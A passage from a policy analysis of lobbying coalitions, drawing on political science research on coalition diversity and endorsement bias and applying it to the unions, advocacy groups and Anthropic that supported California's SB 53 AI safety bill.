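A diverse coalition can also help after a bill passes. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed comments that groups had jointly signed on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with different kinds of organisations, but coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business had no such advantage. A campaign whose law leaves details to an agency, as the RAISE Act does, might therefore want to keep partners whose votes in the legislature it no longer needs.

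In an extract from her later book *Power to the Partners*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Dwidar draws on 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. She concludes that successful coalitions combined members with different specialties and were organised so that members could learn and adapt. A long list of diverse endorsers who never speak to one another would meet only the first condition.

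Case studies give a better idea of how unlike partners help. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), Robin Phinney describes how advocates for poor Americans worked with diverse partners before the federal welfare reform of 1996. They pooled different kinds of resources and chose different partners for different issues. A safety group could likewise work with a union on whistleblowers and with a developer on incident reports without asking the two to agree about everything. But welfare reform is a single case, so it can't show how often such alliances succeed.

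Adding dissimilar partners may also affect how hard a coalition's members work. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see its membership as a sign that it will win.

### Groups that join likely winners

If groups look for signs that a bill will succeed before they support it, a correlation between support and success may be poor evidence that the support helped. Suppose that 50 of 100 bills are strong, with an 80 per cent chance of passing, and 50 are weak, with a 20 per cent chance. Endorsements have no effect, but groups prefer winners and endorse 40 of the strong bills and 10 of the weak ones. On average, 34 of the 50 endorsed bills pass, compared with 16 of the other 50. The endorsed bills pass more than twice as often only because groups chose bills that were already likely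 to pass.

The bias can also run the other way. Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, combined statistics with interviews and found that groups saw large benefits in an alliance when it already included organisations they thought essential to success, and when they faced strong organised opposition. Coalitions look more effective than they are when groups join for the first reason, because they are drawn to bills that are likely to pass, and less effective when groups join for the second, because they are drawn to hard fights. This may be one reason why Pritoni and colleagues found conflicting results in the studies they reviewed.

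The effect of a coalition's diversity is also hard to separate from the effect of the bill's content. A moderate bill can attract both unions and companies because it requires little of anyone, and it may pass for the same reason. Researchers can adjust for factors such as the sponsor's party or committee seat, but a bill's mildness is hard to measure.

A campaign could test the effect of an endorsement directly. If a union joined a week before a vote, the campaign could tell a randomly chosen half of the undecided legislators at once, ask both halves how they plan to vote, and then tell the rest. One bill would provide too few legislators for a firm conclusion, so several campaigns would have to combine their results.

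### SB 53's supporters

SB 53 had three sponsors. Encode and the Secure AI Project work on AI safety, while Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis lists their allies but doesn't record what the sponsors or the unions asked for. The next table therefore shows the provisions that might have interested each kind of supporter. The last column is inferred from the officials' jobs and the supporters' interests.

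| Supporters | What the bill offered them | Officials they might have moved |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and the Secure AI Project | Safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Wiener, and legislators already worried about severe risks |
| Economic Security California Action | Perhaps the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Democrats interested in economic policy |
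| California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the Iron Workers | Three seats on the body planning CalCompute | The Assembly's speaker, and Democrats with union support |
| University of California | Preference as CalCompute's home | Legislators with campuses in their districts |
| Common Sense Media and other children's groups | No duties specific to children | Members of the privacy committee |
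| Anthropic | Many of the changes it had sought in 2024, and duties on its rivals | Newsom, and legislators afraid of burdening companies |

The sponsors probably influenced the bill's content more than its chances of passing. Wiener already supported it, so persuading him would not have added a vote, but they could help him decide which amendments to accept. If they had withdrawn over the late changes, he would have found it harder to present the bill as a serious safety measure. They stayed, which suggests they still preferred the amended bill to no law.

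The bill offered the unions and the university seats on a planning body that has no say over safety frameworks or incident reports, so its safety duties were almost unchanged. If those seats won any support, they easily pass the admission test, because *b* hardly changed and even a slightly better chance of passing was enough. The public computing cluster might have made an appropriations committee more reluctant, because it needs public money. The bill reduced that risk by creating the planning body only if the legislature funded it.

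The timing counts against the idea that the seats were added late in exchange for union support. The seats were already in the bill's 8 July text, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary listed technology advocacy groups but no unions as supporters. By September the summary mentioned labour, though individual unions could have backed the bill before the committee mentioned them.

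Union support was probably insurance by the time SB 53 reached the Assembly floor. The bill won 59 votes and needed 41, so union opposition would have had to cost it 19 votes to defeat it. The unions could have mattered more earlier, when the Appropriations Committee was deciding behind closed doors whether to release the bill. The children's groups' contribution is harder to judge. They may have asked for nothing, in which case even a small effect on one hesitant legislator would have made them worth having.

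Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the list, had a better chance of influencing Governor Newsom, the last doubtful official. It also stood to gain from a law that made its rivals publish their safety policies, since it already published its own. In its letter to the legislature, it argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and disclosure.

Whether Anthropic passed the admission test depends on how likely Newsom was to sign a stronger bill, and on how much of the late weakening was meant to please the company. Suppose a supporter of the July version thought it had an 80 per cent chance of becoming law, and that the later changes cut its value by a quarter. Even partners who made passage certain could not have justified those changes. If the supporter put the chance at 50 per cent, the changes were worthwhile only if they raised it above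 67 per cent. People who agree on the facts about SB 53 can still disagree about how likely the July version was to become law, and Newsom's signature on the weaker bill doesn't show whether he would have signed the stronger one.

The opposition was less varied, as all nine organisations that opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended were business or trade associations. That fits Lorenz's finding, but the bill had also lost its audits and most of its penalties by then, so the mix of supporters is only one possible reason for its success.

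The same list of supporters could have a different effect in Washington. It includes the California arm of Indivisible, a progressive network that formed to resist President Trump. In Sacramento, where Democrats hold large majorities, its endorsement was unlikely to lose the bill a vote it needed. In the US Senate, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January but need 60 votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. The same endorsement might drive away one of the four or more Republicans they would need.
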